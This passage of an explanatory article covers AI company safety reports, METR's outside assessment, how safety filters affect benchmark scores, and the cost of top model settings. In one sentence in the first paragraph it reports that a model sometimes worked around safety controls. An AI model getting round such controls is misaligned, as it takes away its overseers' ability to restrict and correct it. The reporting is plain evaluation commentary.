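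Companies now also publish long safety reports. In one from September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in an automated check for misaligned behavior, and that in rare cases it had worked around safety controls. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes an outside assessment by METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial advance on tasks with checkable results but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR says that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Microsoft's 2016 speech recognition announcement included nothing comparable, though few customers are likely to read a safety report before they buy.

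Some published scores still describe a product most customers can't use. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score for Fable 5 without its safety filters applies to a version the public can't use, and that a score with the filters can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Anthropic's table now gives most scores with the filters on, but its main cybersecurity results are for Mythos 5.2, which only approved organizations can use.

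The model with the best score may also be too expensive for the job. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model at its highest setting ranked first of 74 on the firm's general index and averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. A company that answers thousands of customer questions a day would have to use a cheaper setting or a different model, and test it before relying on it.
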